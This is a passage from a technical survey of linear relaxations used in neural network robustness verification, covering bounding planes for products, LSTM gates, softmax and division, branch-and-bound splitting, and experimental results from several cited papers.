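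All these bounds become easy to compare in terms of one quantity. With $p$ and $q$ again the positions of $x$ and $y$ as fractions of their ranges, let $v = p + q - 1$. This is 0 on the crease between $L_1$ and $L_2$, $-1$ at the corner $(l_x, l_y)$ and $1$ at $(u_x, u_y)$. Measured from the middle plane in units of $D/2$, the heights are:

| Lower bound | Height above the middle plane, in units of $D/2$ |
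|---|---|
| Envelope | $\lvert v\rvert$ |
| Quadratic | $v^2$ |
| Interpolated plane | $(2\lambda - 1)\,v$ |
| Tangent to the quadratic at $v_0$ | $2v_0 v - v_0^2$ |

The quadratic smooths the crease in the envelope. It touches the envelope along that crease and at all four corners of the rectangle. The table also shows that the coordinates of the point of contact matter only through $v_0$, so one of the two tuned numbers is redundant.

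The dominance result already rules out that a tangent beats interpolation for a single product, but here one can see by how much it loses. If $v_0$ is between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, the tangent is parallel to the interpolated plane with $\lambda = 1/2 + v_0$ and lies $Dv_0^2/2$ below it everywhere. If $v_0$ is larger than $1/2$, then $L_2$ is at least as high as the tangent on the whole rectangle, because

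$$v - (2v_0 v - v_0^2) \;\ge\; (1 - v_0)^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

The same holds for $L_1$ when $v_0$ is below $-1/2$.

### What Huang and colleagues measured

Huang and colleagues tested both families on sentiment classifiers set up like those of Shi and colleagues, with one to three layers, on Yelp and SST. They took 20 correctly classified sentences per dataset and perturbed one word at a time, which gave 60 sentence-position pairs for Yelp and 50 for SST. For each pair, a binary search of about 15 queries found the largest radius that each method could certify. The average radii for Euclidean perturbations were:

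| Dataset, layers | Fixed planes | Tuned tangents | Tuned interpolation | Gain of interpolation over fixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST, 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST, 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

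There are 18 such averages across all three norms. Interpolation had the largest every time, beating the fixed planes by 0.3% to 10%. Tuned tangents did worse than the fixed planes in five cases and tied with them in one.

The averages agree with the algebra, but tangents still gave the single largest radius in 76 of the 990 comparisons, and 63 of those 76 were on one-layer models. These wins are probably due to the search, because the tangents start from the middle plane, while interpolation starts next to $L_1$ with a small gradient and may not get far enough. Starting both searches from the middle plane would have separated the effect of the planes from the effect of the starting point.

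The fixed planes also did strictly better in 54 comparisons, 43 of them on the one-layer SST model. In theory this should not happen, because the interpolated family contains the fixed planes, and Huang and colleagues attribute it to the non-convex search. Running the fixed planes as well and keeping the better bound would avoid the problem with little extra computation.

Their headline figure needs some care. The introduction claims that the approach can verify 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. That reads like a success rate on problems where the baseline had failed, but the experiments section says something weaker, that the new method did better than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. The table of wins fits the weaker claim. Interpolation won 773 comparisons outright and tangents 76, which together make 849 out of 990, or 86%. So the denominator is probably all the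 comparisons, and the numerator counts any improvement, however small. (One entry must be a misprint, since it credits interpolation with 54 wins among 50 pairs. Capping it at 50 still leaves 85%.)

A second experiment measured interval widths in the three-layer models at the outputs of their six dot-product modules. The radius was fixed at 0.3, above the average certified radius of both models. Tuning made the intervals narrower than the baseline's, and the advantage grew with depth, as expected if each improvement shrinks the rectangles of the next layer.

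For a three-layer model, a single query took up to 100 seconds with tuning and up to 21 seconds without. With about 15 queries per pair, a full search for the radius could therefore take up to 25 minutes instead of 5.

### A rule that skips the search

Liu and colleagues also propose a much faster method, r-BuFFeT, which sets each weight to 0 or 1 by the least-area rule described earlier. The rule picks $L_1$ or $L_2$ depending on whether $L_2 - L_1$ extends further below zero or above it. These two distances are always equal over the full rectangle, so the rule also requires information about how $x$ and $y$ vary together.

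In the first layer, tracing both factors back to the input doesn't provide that information. Queries and keys there are affine functions of the perturbed embedding, which ranges over a region symmetric about its centre. At the centre, $x$ and $y$ are both at their midpoints, so $L_2 - L_1$ is zero. Because $L_2 - L_1$ is also affine in the embedding, its range is symmetric about zero, and the tie is exact however carefully the verifier computes that range.

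A nonlinear operation can break the symmetry. Let $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $y = -s$ with $s$ in $[-1, 1]$. Then $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $y$ in $[-1, 1]$, and

$$L_1 = -x, \qquad L_2 = x + y - 1, \qquad L_2 - L_1 = 2x - s - 1.$$

On the rectangle, $L_2 - L_1$ ranges from $-2$ to $2$. But the usual upper line for the ReLU gives $x \le (s + 1)/2$, and substituting this bound shows that the difference is never positive. $L_1$ is therefore at least as good as $L_2$ for every input, and the rule correctly selects it.

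How the published program breaks ties is less clear. The paper takes the ranges of $x$ and $y$ from "the preceding operations", a phrase that leaves open whether the program traces both factors to the input jointly. If the program has a default for ties, that default determines the planes for most products in the first layer. A default of $\lambda = 1$, for instance, would replace $L_1$ and $U_1$ with their mirror images $L_2$ and $U_2$. Rounding error could determine the planes for other products.

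Even with good ranges, the rule can never choose a plane between the two ends, such as the middle plane that certified the toy example. It also doesn't account for the rest of the margin, which can make the locally worse plane the better choice.

### Fourteen hundred verification tasks

Liu and colleagues compared both methods with the fixed planes on ten models. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on SST or Yelp, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, which has four layers. Each model had 140 tasks, for 1,400 in total. Each task was to find the largest radius that each method could certify when one word's embedding was perturbed within an $\ell_1$ ball.

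On one-layer models the three methods were close. The differences grew with depth:

- At six layers, the rule certified radii up to 1.8 times the baseline's, and optimization up to 3.6 times.
- On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times.

These figures are for the best individual tasks rather than averages, so they can't be compared directly with the gains of a few percent that Huang and colleagues report. Liu and colleagues also tested deeper models, with up to six layers, where looser bounds leave more room for improvement.

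The rule did worse than the fixed planes on a few tasks, in the six-layer Yelp model and both versions of TinyBERT. Optimization did worse on only one, in the three-layer Yelp model. Huang and colleagues' optimization lost far more often, in 54 of 990 comparisons, although both methods search over the same planes. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues searched for longer. Their optimization took between 33 and 97 times as long as the baseline, while the maximum times that Huang and colleagues give differ by a factor of about 5.

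The average times to find a radius, on two GPUs, were:

| Model | Fixed planes | Rule | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| SST, 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| SST, 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 8.1 s | 9.4 s | 673 s |
| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 175 s |

The rule adds little time. Optimization increases the running time from seconds to minutes, but the slowdown relative to the baseline doesn't keep growing with depth, because each iteration takes about as long as one baseline run and the number of iterations stays roughly the same.

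Much of that time may be avoidable. Liu and colleagues reran three Yelp problems for 1,000 iterations to watch the bound improve. In one, the search began from random weights, and the bound became positive after about 100 iterations but took about 600 to match the bound from the fixed planes. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ would have matched it immediately, and Liu and colleagues name this as future work. In another, the fixed planes could not prove the property, but the search succeeded after about 800 iterations.

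They also caution that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few other meaningful words. A larger certified radius is good evidence of tighter bounds, but it may not protect against many more word substitutions.

### How much comes from the products

Tuning usually covers other operations too, so it is hard to isolate how much the products contribute. *Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* reports the combined effect. For the image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the test set excluded every image that CROWN could verify with fixed relaxations, so every image that tuning verified there was a gain. On four small vision transformers, tuning without splitting verified 1, 3, 11 and 7 images. Attacks had failed on 67, 92, 72 and 69 images, so most of those that might be provable remained unverified. On two LSTMs, tuning alone verified 16 and 9 of 100 images.

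On another LSTM, trained on handwritten digits, attacks had failed on 98 images. The tuned bounds verified 82 of these, while PROVER, a verifier built specifically for recurrent networks, verified 63.

The same work also compares the tuned bounds with a verifier by Wei and colleagues that uses tighter bounds on the softmax. The test used 500 digit images and three self-attention networks of increasing size. Tuning verified more images on the two smaller networks, 444 against 406 and 388 against 358, but fewer on the largest, 176 against 206.

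Liu and colleagues come closest to separating the two. On their three-layer SST model, they fixed the radius and measured how much each change raised the lower bound on the margin, relative to the size of the baseline's bound. The softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues raised it by 1.18% on average, tuning the product planes raised it by 0.46%, and doing both raised it by 1.61%. The gains are nearly additive, as expected when improving two different operations. At this depth, the softmax was the larger source of removable looseness.

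## Gates, divisions and derivatives

Softmax multiplies an exponential by the reciprocal of a sum, and LSTM gates multiply a sigmoid by a hyperbolic tangent. In both cases, the factors are nonlinear functions of quantities that the verifier has already bounded.

There are two ways to bound such an operation. The modular method bounds each factor by lines and substitutes those lines into a McCormick plane. It needs no new rule, because the rules for the sigmoid, the tanh and multiplication already exist. The direct method bounds the whole function, such as $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, by a plane in $x$ and $y$, and requires a new derivation or search for every combination of functions.

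### One gate, two routes

Let $x$ and $y$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$. The factors $a = \sigma(x)$ and $b = \tanh(y)$ then lie in $[0.269, 0.731]$ and $[-0.762, 0.762]$, and the first lower plane for their product is

$$L_1 = -0.762a + 0.269b + 0.205.$$

The signs call for an upper line for the sigmoid and a lower line for the tanh. The lines with the least mean gap pass through one end of the curve and touch it again on the other side of zero:

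$$\sigma(x) \le 0.236x + 0.505, \qquad \tanh(y) \ge 0.816y - 0.055.$$

Substituting them gives the two-step plane $-0.179x + 0.220y - 0.194$. A direct plane for the same surface is $-0.1x + 0.281y - 0.176$. Their gaps are:

| Point $(x, y)$ | $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ | Gap of two-step plane | Gap of direct plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, -1)$ | −0.205 | 0.029 | 0.152 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | 0.205 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, -1)$ | −0.557 | 0.036 | 0 |
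| $(1, 1)$ | 0.557 | 0.711 | 0.552 |
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0.194 | 0.176 |

On this square, the gap at the centre equals the mean gap, because the surface averages zero and a plane's average is its height at the centre. The direct route is therefore tighter on average, by about 9%.

No plane can do better on this measure. A valid lower plane can be at most $0.205$ at $(-1, 1)$ and $-0.557$ at $(1, -1)$. Its height at the centre is the average of its heights at these two points, so it can be at most $-0.176$ there. This limit is exactly $-D/4$, where $D$ is the area of the rectangle of $a$ and $b$. The product alone therefore accounts for 0.176 of the two-step gap, and the two lines add the other 0.018, most of it from the tanh. Interpolating towards $L_2$ doesn't help, since the middle plane has a mean gap of 0.203 and $L_2$ has one of 0.219.

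But the two-step plane is much closer to the surface at $(-1, -1)$, where every plane with the least mean gap is at least 0.052 away. As with bare products, the better plane for a proof depends on where the margin is smallest.

For a bare product, a plane is a valid bound if it is valid at the four corners. This test is not sufficient when bounding a surface such as $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ directly. The plane $0.381y - 0.176$ passes it as a lower bound, but lies 0.0056 above the surface near $(1, -0.85)$. Methods that search for planes to bound such surfaces therefore need another guarantee of soundness.

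### Planes for LSTM gates

An LSTM reads its input one frame at a time and carries a cell state $c$ from each frame to the next. At every frame it computes

$$c_{\text{new}} = \sigma(f)\,c + \sigma(i)\tanh(g), \qquad h = \sigma(o)\tanh(c_{\text{new}}),$$

where $f$, $i$, $g$ and $o$ are affine functions of the current frame and the previous output $h$. That makes three products per hidden unit and frame. An LSTM with 32 units reading 14 frames has 1,344 of them, and each needs a lower and an upper plane.

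Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) describe the bounds in *POPQORN* as the first guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks. Their method first bounds the earlier hidden and cell states, which gives a rectangle for each product. A valid pair of bounding planes always exists, because the horizontal planes at the surface's minimum and maximum over the rectangle are valid bounds. To get tighter planes, the method chooses the three coefficients of each plane by solving a constrained optimization problem with gradient descent. It then substitutes the planes backward from the last frame with the usual sign rule. The planes depend on the ranges, which depend on the radius, so a binary search for the certified radius has to recompute both at every step.

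The plane is sound only if it stays on one side of the surface at every point of the rectangle. A numerical search may satisfy this constraint only approximately. Bounding the largest violation and shifting the plane by that bound restores soundness. Lowering the plane $0.381y - 0.176$ by 0.0056 makes it sound and raises its mean gap to 0.182, which is still smaller than that of the two-step plane.

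Ko and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with every frame free to move within its own Euclidean ball. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, the average radii were:

| Frames | Certified radius | Radius at which an attack succeeded | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.232 | 1.332 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.140 | 1.073 | 13% |
| 14 | 0.059 | 0.909 | 7% |

The radius applies to each frame separately, so longer sequences allow more total change at the same radius. From 4 frames to 14, the certified radius falls by about three quarters, but the certified distance over the whole input falls by only about half.

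Plain recurrent networks of the same size, which have no gates and hence no products, had certified radii of 0.203, 0.105 and 0.049, slightly smaller than the LSTMs'. The comparison proves little because these are different trained networks, but it gives no sign that the gate products kept the LSTMs' radii small.

The search was slow, though. On 16 GPUs, 1,000 samples took about four hours with 4 frames and about a day with 14 frames, or roughly 4 and 23 GPU-minutes per sample.

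Ko and colleagues also computed a radius for each word in a question classifier. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question that the model classified as asking about an entity, and "mountain" in one about a location.

PROVER, the recurrent-network verifier, replaces the gradient search with linear programming. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a formula is hard to get because finding the lower plane for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ exactly means solving for six unknowns at once: three coefficients, the two coordinates of a contact point and a Lagrange multiplier. Fixing a finite set of points in the rectangle makes the problem linear. The total gap at those points is linear in the three coefficients, and so are the constraints that keep the plane below the surface at each point.

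This kind of linear program enforces the bound only at the points it includes. With just the four corners, it could return the unsound plane above. Adding points reduces the possible violation, but a proof still requires the final shift.

The same work then adapts its planes to the property to be proved, as later verifiers do for bare products.

*Cert-RNN* (2021), by Du, Ji and colleagues, goes back to formulas. The sigmoid and the tanh both bend upwards below zero and downwards above it, so the cases depend on whether each input's range is negative, positive or straddles zero, which gives at most nine combinations for two inputs. Du and colleagues derive exact expressions for the bounding planes in these cases, and they prove the planes sound instead of checking them numerically.

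*Cert-RNN* uses zonotopes, with separate rules for a sigmoid times a tanh and for a sigmoid times a plain variable. A zonotope needs parallel lower and upper planes, but on the square $[-1, 1]^2$ this restriction loosens the bounds only slightly. The best parallel pair is $0.384y \pm 0.179$, so each plane's mean gap is 0.179, compared with 0.176 without the restriction.

### Gated feed-forward layers

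In a SwiGLU gated layer, each entry is $\mathrm{Swish}(p)\,q = p\,\sigma(p)\,q$, where $p$ and $q$ are affine in the layer's input. Shi and colleagues verified transformers with plain ReLU layers, so their results don't show how much such gates would reduce the certified radii.

A verifier can build a sound bound on $p\,\sigma(p)\,q$ from parts it already has, but the tightness of the bound depends on how the verifier groups the three factors. Let $p$ and $q$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$. If the verifier treats Swish, $p\,\sigma(p)$, as one function of $p$, its range is $[-0.269, 0.731]$, which has width 1, and the rectangle for the final product has area 2. If it multiplies $p$ by $\sigma(p)$ as though they were independent, interval arithmetic gives $[-0.731, 0.731]$, so the area rises to 2.92 and all the gaps of the final product's McCormick planes grow by 46%.

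A sigmoid never varies by more than 1, so the area $D$ for an LSTM gate is at most the width of the other factor. SwiGLU has no such bound because the range of Swish is unbounded. When $p$ is large and positive, $\mathrm{Swish}(p)$ is close to $p$, so doubling the ranges of $p$ and $q$ roughly quadruples the gaps.

The number of products is a smaller concern. Shi and colleagues use feed-forward layers with 512 hidden units. Adding one gate to each unit would create 16,384 products per layer for a 32-word sentence, about 3% of the 524,288 uncertain products that attention can create in a single layer.

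### Division

Shi and colleagues bound $x/y$ for $y > 0$ by first bounding the reciprocal $r = 1/y$ with lines and then bounding the product $x r$. They chose this method because testing the corners is enough for a product but not for a quotient.

They are right that it fails, but their printed example doesn't show this. They take $x$ and $y$ in $[0.05, 0.15]$ and the plane $10x - 20y + 2$, and place the smallest gap, $x/y$ minus the plane, at the centre, $(0.1, 0.1)$. The gap there is 0, but at the corner $(0.05, 0.05)$ it is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. The smallest gap for a quotient can never be strictly inside the rectangle, because for fixed $y$ the gap is linear in $x$ and its slope changes with $y$.

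Checking only the four corners is not sufficient, because a plane that does not exceed $x/y$ at any corner can still exceed it in the middle of an edge. For example, the plane $10x - 10y + 1$ passes the corner test, but at $(0.05, 0.07)$ it equals 0.8 while the quotient is about 0.714.

On this rectangle the detour through the reciprocal loses precision. The tangent at $y = 0.1$ gives $1/y \ge 20 - 100y$, and substituting it into $L_1$ for $x r$ gives

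$$\frac{x}{y} \;\ge\; 6.67x - 5y + 0.67,$$

which is 0.167 below the quotient at the centre. The failed plane overshoots by at most 0.086, so lowering it by that amount makes it sound, and it is then only 0.086 below the quotient at the centre. Its mean gap is also smaller, 0.184 against 0.265.

Bounding a softmax through the reciprocal of its denominator adds another constraint. The denominator is a sum of exponentials, and the verifier can bound its reciprocal only if the lower bound on the sum stays above zero. A tangent to $e^s$ at $s = d$ reaches zero at $s = d - 1$, so Shi and colleagues keep the tangent point less than 1 above the lower end of the range. For a score in $[-3, 3]$, the tangent point must be below $-2$. Even the tangent at $-2$ reaches only about 0.8 at $s = 3$, where $e^s$ is about 20.

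### Softmax without the internal product

The numerator of a softmax weight also appears in the denominator, but the quotient rule treats the two as independent. Suppose two words have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ in $[-1, 1]$. The numerator $e^{s_1}$ can reach 2.72 and the denominator $e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}$ can fall to 0.74, so dividing the intervals gives an upper bound of 3.69 on the weight. A softmax weight cannot exceed 1, and the true maximum here is 0.881.

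Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator removes the problem:

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} e^{s_j - s_1}}.$$

This form has no product left in it, only exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal. For the two words, $s_2 - s_1$ lies in $[-2, 2]$, and interval arithmetic now gives the exact range $[0.119, 0.881]$. Bonaert and colleagues used this form in DeepT. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, point out that it saves the multiplication that Shi and colleagues need. (The later multiplication of weights by values remains.)

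Wei and colleagues then tighten the bounds by linearizing later. The sum of exponentials is convex, so it can serve as its own lower bound, and only the upper bound needs a chord. The reciprocal is also convex, so they bound it the same way. This gives a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on the weight, and a linear verifier can use any tangent plane of either.

Their second decomposition takes the logarithm of the weight, which is minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and then exponentiates. This log-sum-exp function is convex too. Wei and colleagues prove that the new upper bound is never looser than the first. They prove the same for the lower bound only with two inputs, and there are exceptions with more inputs.

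The two-word example shows how much each step gains. When both scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5, and the bounds at that point are:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lines for the exponentials and the reciprocal | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Convex bounds, same decomposition | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Convex bounds through log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |
| Best lines for the whole function | 0.473 | 0.527 |

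The last row is possible because a two-word softmax is a sigmoid of $s_1 - s_2$, and a verifier can bound a sigmoid directly. This gives much tighter bounds than any of the decompositions. The upper bound in the first row is even looser than the constant bound 0.881.

With more words, the softmax depends on many variables and no such simple formula is available. In numerical tests by Wei and colleagues, the log-sum-exp lower bound had a mean gap smaller by a factor of 3 or more in some regimes, and the log-sum-exp upper bound improved on their first upper bound by about a factor of 2.

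*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tries to bound the whole softmax at once with planes. Each softmax weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. Reversing the signs of the other scores makes the weight increase in every input, so its minimum is at the corner where every input is lowest. The lower plane meets the surface at that corner, and the upper plane meets it at the opposite corner.

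The method computes the slope in each input separately, with the other inputs held at that corner. For the lower plane, the slope is the smaller of the partial derivative at the corner and the slope of the chord across that input's range. Working one input at a time avoids a number of cases that grows as $3^n$ for $n$ words.

But the printed formulas are not sound, and a two-word softmax is enough to see it. Let $s_1$ lie in $[0, 2]$ and $s_2$ in $[-2, 0]$. At the lowest corner both scores are 0 and the weight is 0.5. Each chord has slope 0.190, less than the derivative 0.25, so the lower plane is

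$$0.5 + 0.190s_1 - 0.190s_2.$$

At $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = -2$ the lower plane is 1.26, but the weight is only 0.98. Exchanging the two ranges makes the upper plane fail in the same way, falling to $-0.26$. The slopes are right when only one score changes, but they don't account for the surface flattening when both change. The general theorem for increasing functions has the same flaw. For $x + y - xy$ on the unit square, it gives the lower plane $x + y$, which is 2 at $(1, 1)$, where the function is 1.

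This affects how to read the experiments. Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared *GaLileo* with the method of Shi and colleagues on transformers with 3 to 12 layers, at almost the same running time:

- On SST, the average radii were between 1.0 and 1.4 times the baseline's.
- On Yelp, they were between 1.1 and 2.9 times the baseline's. (The abstract claims up to 3.24, which is more than any ratio in the results.)
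- A zonotope version reached between 0.8 and 3.1 times the radii of DeepT.

If the program follows the printed formulas, some of these radii may not be certified, and part of the gain may come from planes that cut through the surface. Treating the softmax as one function still looks promising, given the last row of the two-word table, but these numbers can't establish how much it gains.

### Products from the chain rule

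Some properties concern a network's derivatives. For example, a local Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change within a region, and a verifier can prove one by bounding the gradient there. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting from the output weights and moving towards the input. At each neuron, it multiplies the incoming gradient $g$ by the derivative $d$ of the activation function.

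In the last hidden layer, $g$ is a trained weight, so the product is exact. One layer earlier, $g$ contains activation derivatives from the layer above, so both factors vary.

For a ReLU, $d$ is 0 when the neuron's input is negative and 1 when it is positive. If the input can have either sign, the verifier knows only that $d$ lies in $[0, 1]$. With $g$ in $[l_g, u_g]$, the McCormick planes for $dg$ become

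$$\begin{aligned}
L_1 &= l_g d, & L_2 &= u_g d + g - u_g, \\
U_1 &= u_g d, & U_2 &= l_g d + g - l_g.
\end{aligned}$$

The derivative of a ReLU jumps, so tracking $d$ back to the input as a linear function is awkward. Suppose that $l_g < 0 < u_g$. Then some interpolated lower plane has no $d$ in it at all, namely the one with weight $\lambda = -l_g/(u_g - l_g)$. The same trick works above. For $g$ in $[-1, 3]$ the two planes are

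$$\frac{g - 3}{4} \;\le\; dg \;\le\; \frac{3(g + 1)}{4}.$$

The upper bound is the chord of a ReLU applied to $g$, because the largest value of $dg$ over all $d$ between 0 and 1 is $\max(0, g)$. The bounds are simpler if $g$ never changes sign. For example, when $g$ is positive, the product lies between 0 and $g$.

Because $d$ lies in $[0, 1]$, multiplying by it also never increases a gradient's absolute value. The area of the rectangle is only $u_g - l_g$, so if looser bounds from the previous step double the range of $g$, the gap doubles instead of quadrupling. When the verifier can prove the sign of a neuron's input, $d$ becomes a constant and the relaxation error disappears.

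Smooth activations keep most of these advantages. The derivative of tanh is always between 0 and 1, and on $[-1, 1]$ it lies in $[0.42, 1]$. With the same $g$ in $[-1, 3]$, this narrower range cuts the area from 4 to 2.32. Because the derivative changes smoothly with the neuron's input, the verifier can also bound it by lines and keep some of its dependence on that input.

Physics-informed networks are harder. They are trained to satisfy a differential equation, and a proof has to bound how far they are from satisfying it, which often involves second derivatives. If a neuron computes $\varphi(z)$ and $z$ depends on a position $t$, then

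$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,\varphi(z) = \varphi''(z)\left(\frac{dz}{dt}\right)^2 + \varphi'(z)\,\frac{d^2z}{dt^2}.$$

The second term is an activation derivative times a propagated quantity, as before. The first term multiplies a square by $\varphi''(z)$, which for tanh ranges from about $-0.77$ to $0.77$, so the verifier often can't determine its sign. The differential equation can add more products. Burgers' equation, a standard test case from fluid dynamics, multiplies the solution by its own slope, and the activation function doesn't fix the range of either factor in advance.

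## Tighter enclosures than one pair of planes

The simplest way to avoid choosing a plane is to keep all four as constraints in a linear program, as global optimization solvers do.

With the same interval bounds, the solver's bound is never worse than the one linear bound propagation gets from any choice of weights, because every interpolated plane is an average of two of these constraints. When the factors are affine in the input, the best weights give the same bound as the solver, so the bound on $xy - t$ stays at $-1/2$. The solver can do better only in deeper networks, where it finds the optimum of its relaxation but a gradient search may not find the best weights.

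This takes a lot of computation for attention. The 524,288 uncertain products in one layer of Shi and colleagues' transformers require about 2.1 million constraints. The solver also needs interval bounds for the factors first. Such a layer has 28,672 factors (queries, keys, values and attention weights), so computing both ends of every interval by linear programming would take 57,344 more solves. A gradient search can instead tighten the intervals and the planes together.

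Some solvers look for the exact answer. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) list mixed-integer programming, quadratic solvers and logic-based solvers such as Marabou among the methods that can give complete answers on small problems but do not scale to dense softmax attention. They note that Liao and colleagues got an exact result for attention using a solver that accepts quadratic constraints, but with sparsemax in place of softmax.

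### Splitting the ranges

A verifier can also cut the ranges into pieces and prove the property on each piece. The envelope's worst gap is $D/4$. Cutting one range into $k$ equal parts reduces it to $D/(4k)$, and cutting both reduces it to $D/(4k^2)$ but produces $k^2$ cases. Cutting one range into $k^2$ parts gives the same gap with the same number of cases, so the choice of which factor to cut matters only if other quantities depend on the factors.

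The margin $xy - t$, with $x = y = t$ and $t$ in $[0, 1]$, shows this. Cut the input at $t = 1/2$, which narrows both factors at once:

- For $t \le 1/2$, both factors lie in $[0, 1/2]$, and $L_2 = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y - \tfrac14 = t - \tfrac14$.
- For $t \ge 1/2$, both lie in $[1/2, 1]$, and $L_1$ is the same plane, $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y - \tfrac14$.

In both halves $m \ge (t - \tfrac14) - t = -\tfrac14$, which is exact. This plane is tangent to the surface at $(1/2, 1/2)$. It isn't valid on the whole unit square, since at $(0, 1)$ it equals $1/4$ while the product is 0. The cut makes it usable by removing the regions around $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, which no real input reaches.

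Cutting only $x$ at $1/2$ and leaving $y$ in $[0, 1]$ also makes two cases, but the best bound is then $-1/3$. The position of the cut matters too, since cutting $t$ at 0.6 instead gives only $-0.3$ on the left piece, even with the best weight.

### Choosing what to split

Splitting every product is impractical in a network with thousands of them, because $n$ independent cuts make $2^n$ cases. GenBaB, the method from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, first tries to prove the property with tuned planes and splits only if that fails. It then picks one neuron at a time, cuts its interval in two, and computes new bounds for both cases. It discards the cases it can prove and keeps splitting the rest until none are left or time runs out.

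GenBaB splits the inputs to nonlinear operations, not the operations themselves. An LSTM's cell state, for example, is an input to both a multiplication and a tanh, so splitting it once tightens the relaxations of both.

GenBaB chooses the neuron by estimating how much each possible cut would improve the final bound. A full backward pass for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB recomputes the planes only for the operations directly after the candidate. This gives a new linear bound on the margin in terms of the candidate, which GenBaB then replaces with linear functions of the input stored during the first pass. The older rule that GenBaB generalizes drops the linear terms at this point, which makes its estimate less precise.

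GenBaB chooses the cutting points before verification starts and stores them in a table. For each possible interval, it looks for the point that minimizes the total volume between the lower and upper bounds on the two sides. For a product alone, the answer is always the middle. Cutting a range at fraction $p$ leaves rectangles of area $pD$ and $(1-p)D$, and with planes of least mean gap the total volume is

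$$\frac{D^2}{2}\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right),$$

which is smallest at $p = 1/2$. The table can therefore make a difference for a product only when a factor also feeds something else, as the cell state does. Building it took about 12 minutes for an LSTM or a vision transformer, once per model.

With a limit of 300 seconds per instance for the image models, the numbers of verified instances were:

| Model | Tuned planes, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting any nonlinearity | Attack failed |
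|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits | 82 | – | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 32 units | 16 | – | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 64 units | 9 | – | 14 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Electricity grid | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

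Splitting verifies 220 more images across the four vision transformers, and splitting only the ReLUs is enough for 213 of them. The other seven need splits at other operations, which include divisions, squares, roots and exponentials as well as products. The LSTMs have no ReLUs, and splitting gains only 2 to 5 images on each.

One likely reason is that splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the function linear on each side, which removes the relaxation error. Halving the range of one factor in a product only halves the error. Many products may share that factor (in a 32-word sentence, each query entry multiplies 32 key entries), but some error remains in all of them.

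### Products in the equations of motion

The balance is different when a network controls a physical system whose equations of motion contain the products. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a program called CLIPPER to verify such systems over many time steps. One of its benchmarks is a simple car whose equations of motion contain $v\cos\theta$ and $v\sin\theta$, where $v$ is the speed and $\theta$ is the heading.

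By default, CLIPPER bounds $v\cos\theta$ as one function of two variables. It first encloses the surface between two piecewise-linear surfaces built on a grid. For any slope, it then shifts a plane until it lies below the lower surface at every grid point. This makes the plane sound everywhere because the lower surface is flat between grid points. Checking a curved surface only at its corners would not guarantee this.

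Akinwande and colleagues compared this joint relaxation with bounding the cosine and the multiplication separately and substituting. After 15 time steps, the set of possible states had a volume of $1.21 \times 10^{-6}$ with the separate relaxations and $4.07 \times 10^{-6}$ with the joint one. The state has four dimensions, so the joint set was about 35% wider per side on average. The separate relaxations took 88 seconds and the joint one took 12. For the LSTM gate, by contrast, the direct plane had the smaller mean gap. This reversal may come partly from the grid, since CLIPPER's joint plane bounds an enclosure of the surface rather than the surface itself.

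CLIPPER can also split the state at an intermediate time step, which tightens every enclosure that uses that state. With a budget of 96 cases, this made the final set 1.4 times smaller for the car than splitting only the starting states did, and 1.7 times smaller for a rotating body whose equations multiply its angular velocities together. Both runs took 15 to 25% longer. Across the main benchmarks, the program never selected a neuron to split. Only 7 of the 500 neurons in the car's controller were uncertain in the first pass, and most of the error that mattered came from the equations of motion.

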